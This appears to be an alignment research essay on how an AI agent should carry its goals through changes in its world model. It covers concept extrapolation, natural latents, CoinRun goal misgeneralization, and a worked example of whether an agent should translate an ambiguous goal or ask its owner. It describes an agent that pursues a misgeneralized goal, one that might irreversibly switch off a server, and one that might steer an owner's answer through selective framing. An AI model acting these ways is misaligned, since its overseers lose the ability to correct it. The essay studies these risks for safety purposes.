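That last condition is hard to apply. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears it will destroy his ideals. He tells his wife to regard him as having ceased to exist if he loses them, but the older man may think he has grown wiser.

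Pettigrew proposes that the decision maker give weight to the values of past, present and future selves. Suppose someone values remaining childless at 5, now and later. They value having a child at 2 now, but would value it at 8 after becoming a parent. If the future self gets weight w, having a child is worth 2(1 − w) + 8w, which exceeds 5 when w is above 1/2. Paul objects that this treats one's future self like another person and assumes the two scales of value are comparable.

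If an AI works for other people and a discovery makes it value something new, it can ask whether they would value that too. A person in Paul's situation has nobody whose wishes could settle the question.

### When a concept has several successors

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, discusses *model splintering*, in which the concepts that define a goal break down. *Concept extrapolation* is the task of extending those concepts past that point. He describes a continuum that runs from deciding whether a repainted car is still a car to discovering new physics.

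Some concepts have one clear successor in a new theory. Energy in relativity isn't quite the same as energy in Newton's physics, but the continuity is obvious. The old idea of temperature has at least two successors, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. An agent that had to keep people warm would need to know which one mattered.

Armstrong's group built a test from pictures of faces. In the training data, pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" on them, and pictures of unsmiling people have "sad". Later pictures combine smiles with "sad" and unsmiling faces with "happy". The AI should produce several candidates for what its labels could have meant, instead of picking one rule.

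There are always many more candidate features than people notice. In a related task, each image shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People notice the upper digit and the lower digit, but any curve in either digit could also be used to classify the images. New images without labels help to narrow the candidates. The useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits if the new images often show a zero above a one, and between the left and right halves if they join the left half of one digit to the right half of another. The agent can therefore learn from experience which features vary separately, but not which of them it should care about.

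When several candidate goals are reasonable, Armstrong suggests combining them with diminishing returns, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one plan scores 100 on the first goal and 1 on the second, another scores 1 and 100, and a third scores 40 on both. Simple addition favors either of the extreme plans, with 101 against 80. Adding natural logarithms favors the balanced plan, with 7.4 against 4.6. The balanced plan avoids the risk of scoring only 1 on the right goal, but it scores 60 points less on that goal than the best plan for it would.

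His interviewer, Daniel Filan, points out that candidate readings can be exact opposites. "Keep my bank balance high" fits all past data, but so does "keep it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, then keep it low". After that point, any gain under one reading is an equal loss under the other, so no compromise is possible. Armstrong replies that the agent should ignore a reversal unless something in the person's behavior suggests it. He also concedes that the combination is a placeholder and doesn't really work for strictly opposed values.

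Armstrong's reply deals with arbitrary reversals but leaves a harder problem. The agent needs to know that the length of a blockchain is irrelevant to what someone wants, while the loss of consciousness would be extremely relevant. Armstrong acknowledges that this knowledge comes from human judgment. His mathematical framework can represent any change of ontology, but that includes cases where extrapolation fails as well as cases where it succeeds, and he isn't sure the framework is useful.

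### Concepts that another model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains its concepts. In their framework, Alice and Bob each explain two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, by means of a *latent variable*, something they don't observe directly. For example, X₁ and X₂ could be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas, and the latent variable could be its temperature. The theorem uses these conditions:

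- Agreement: Alice's and Bob's models give the same probabilities to all values of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of the latent variable is known.
- Redundancy: the value of Alice's latent variable can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Temperature approximately qualifies, because it can be determined from either region and, once it is known, the details of one region provide almost no information about the other.

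If agreement and mediation hold, Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy is sufficient because Bob's variable has to account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. If each of them reveals Alice's variable, it is part of what they have in common, so Bob's variable must determine it. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He could equally use X₂. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each reveal it.

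The result tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. If these errors are ε_med and ε_red, the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains once Bob's is known is at most

ε_med + 2 × ε_red

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, with every bias equally likely in advance. The second batch usually makes it clear whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty. Mediation holds exactly, so the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

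This could help an agent before it makes any discovery. If its goal concerns the temperature of a server room, it can check whether separate parts of the room reveal the same temperature. If they do, any later theory must contain the temperature in some form, provided the theory makes the same predictions about those parts and fully explains the connection between them.

Agreement between the old and new models is the most doubtful condition, because agents often change models when the old one predicts badly. The models need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, but even there they may agree only approximately. In the discussion of *Natural Latents* on the forum LessWrong, its authors acknowledge that the theorem isn't always robust to small disagreements of this kind, but say that a version based on Solomonoff's work avoids the difficulty to some extent. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny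 Mixtures* examines this weakness.

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. The authors announced a proof that would have made a looser kind of natural latent sufficient, then withdrew it after finding a fatal flaw. A commenter adds that people often care about things that ordinary sensors can't determine even approximately. One example may be whether an intruder has copied the data.

The theorem also establishes only that a translation exists. The agent still has to find it, and may then have to decide how to handle distinctions that weren't part of the old concept. For example, even if "carbon" is a natural latent, that doesn't determine whether the diamond maximizer should count carbon-14.

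### What trained agents carry over

Most of these proposals start from a written goal or a concept that somebody can identify, but a trained agent may have neither. In CoinRun, a simple platform game that Armstrong describes in his AXRP interview, researchers trained agents to reach a coin that was always at the far right. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so researchers could not tell from the agents' competence there which goal they had learned.

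The CoinRun agents kept their model of the world but met a situation that their training had left ambiguous. This suggests that a changed model can expose an ambiguity that was already there, and that a designer should look for it during training by separating features that usually occur together.

Two later experiments on language models bear on the question less directly, because neither tests whether a model that adopts a new picture of the world carries its old goal over correctly. Geng and colleagues staged debates and found that the values a model acts on can shift during a conversation, even when the model discovers nothing about how the world works. Singh and colleagues gave agents stated goals in changed computer tasks, and when the agents failed, it was mostly because they didn't revise their strategy.

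Researchers could test this directly by teaching an agent a goal defined by two features that always occur together, then giving it evidence that the features are distinct. They could record which feature the agent pursued, whether it noticed the ambiguity, and whether it asked for clarification. They would also need a control group of agents that saw the features separately from the start.

### Translating, hedging or asking

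Suppose the diagnostic agent's instruction is to keep the server running. When it received the instruction, its model treated a running server and a working website as the same thing. Then it discovers that it can move the website to another machine and switch the old server off. It gives probability 0.7 to the reading "customers can reach the website" and 0.3 to "this machine is on". It can act on the likelier reading, choose a plan acceptable under both, or ask the owner at a cost of 1.

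| Policy | Value if the website matters (0.7) | Value if the machine matters (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate: move the website and switch the server off | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Act cautiously: keep both machines on | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ask, then do what is best | 9 | 5 | 7.8 |

Asking is best here as long as the penalty for asking is below 1.8. Above that, the agent should translate the goal and carry on. But suppose switching the server off would also erase records that exist nowhere else, so the value in the top right becomes −20. The expected value of translating then falls to 1, and caution becomes the best alternative to asking. Asking is now best at any penalty below 2.8.

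These averages assume that a value of 6 means the same under both readings, which is the kind of comparison Paul questions in Pettigrew's proposal. Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead of optimizing for a mixture of readings, especially when the readings call for different strategies. A cautious agent can manage without such precise numbers if it has a plan that is acceptable under every serious reading. No plan meets that condition under Filan's opposed readings, and a plan that looks safe may be harmful under a reading the agent hasn't thought of.

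Asking the programmers can also run into the ontology problem. If the agent's model defines them as objects made of classical atoms, the agent may be unable to find them after it discovers quantum fields. The critics' reply seems stronger here than it did for diamonds, because an agent that learned to recognize its programmers from experience has no reason to lose track of them when its physics changes. An agent that already sends requests to a person every day could also keep using the same channel.

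In practice, the owner may misunderstand the question or may never have considered it. The agent could also influence the answer by choosing which interpretations to describe. So it should explain what it has discovered, what each interpretation would lead it to do, and which consequences would be irreversible. If the owner had no view before, the answer is a new decision about the goal rather than an explanation of what the old instruction meant. The agent should record it as a new decision, because a later discovery may give the owner a reason to reconsider.
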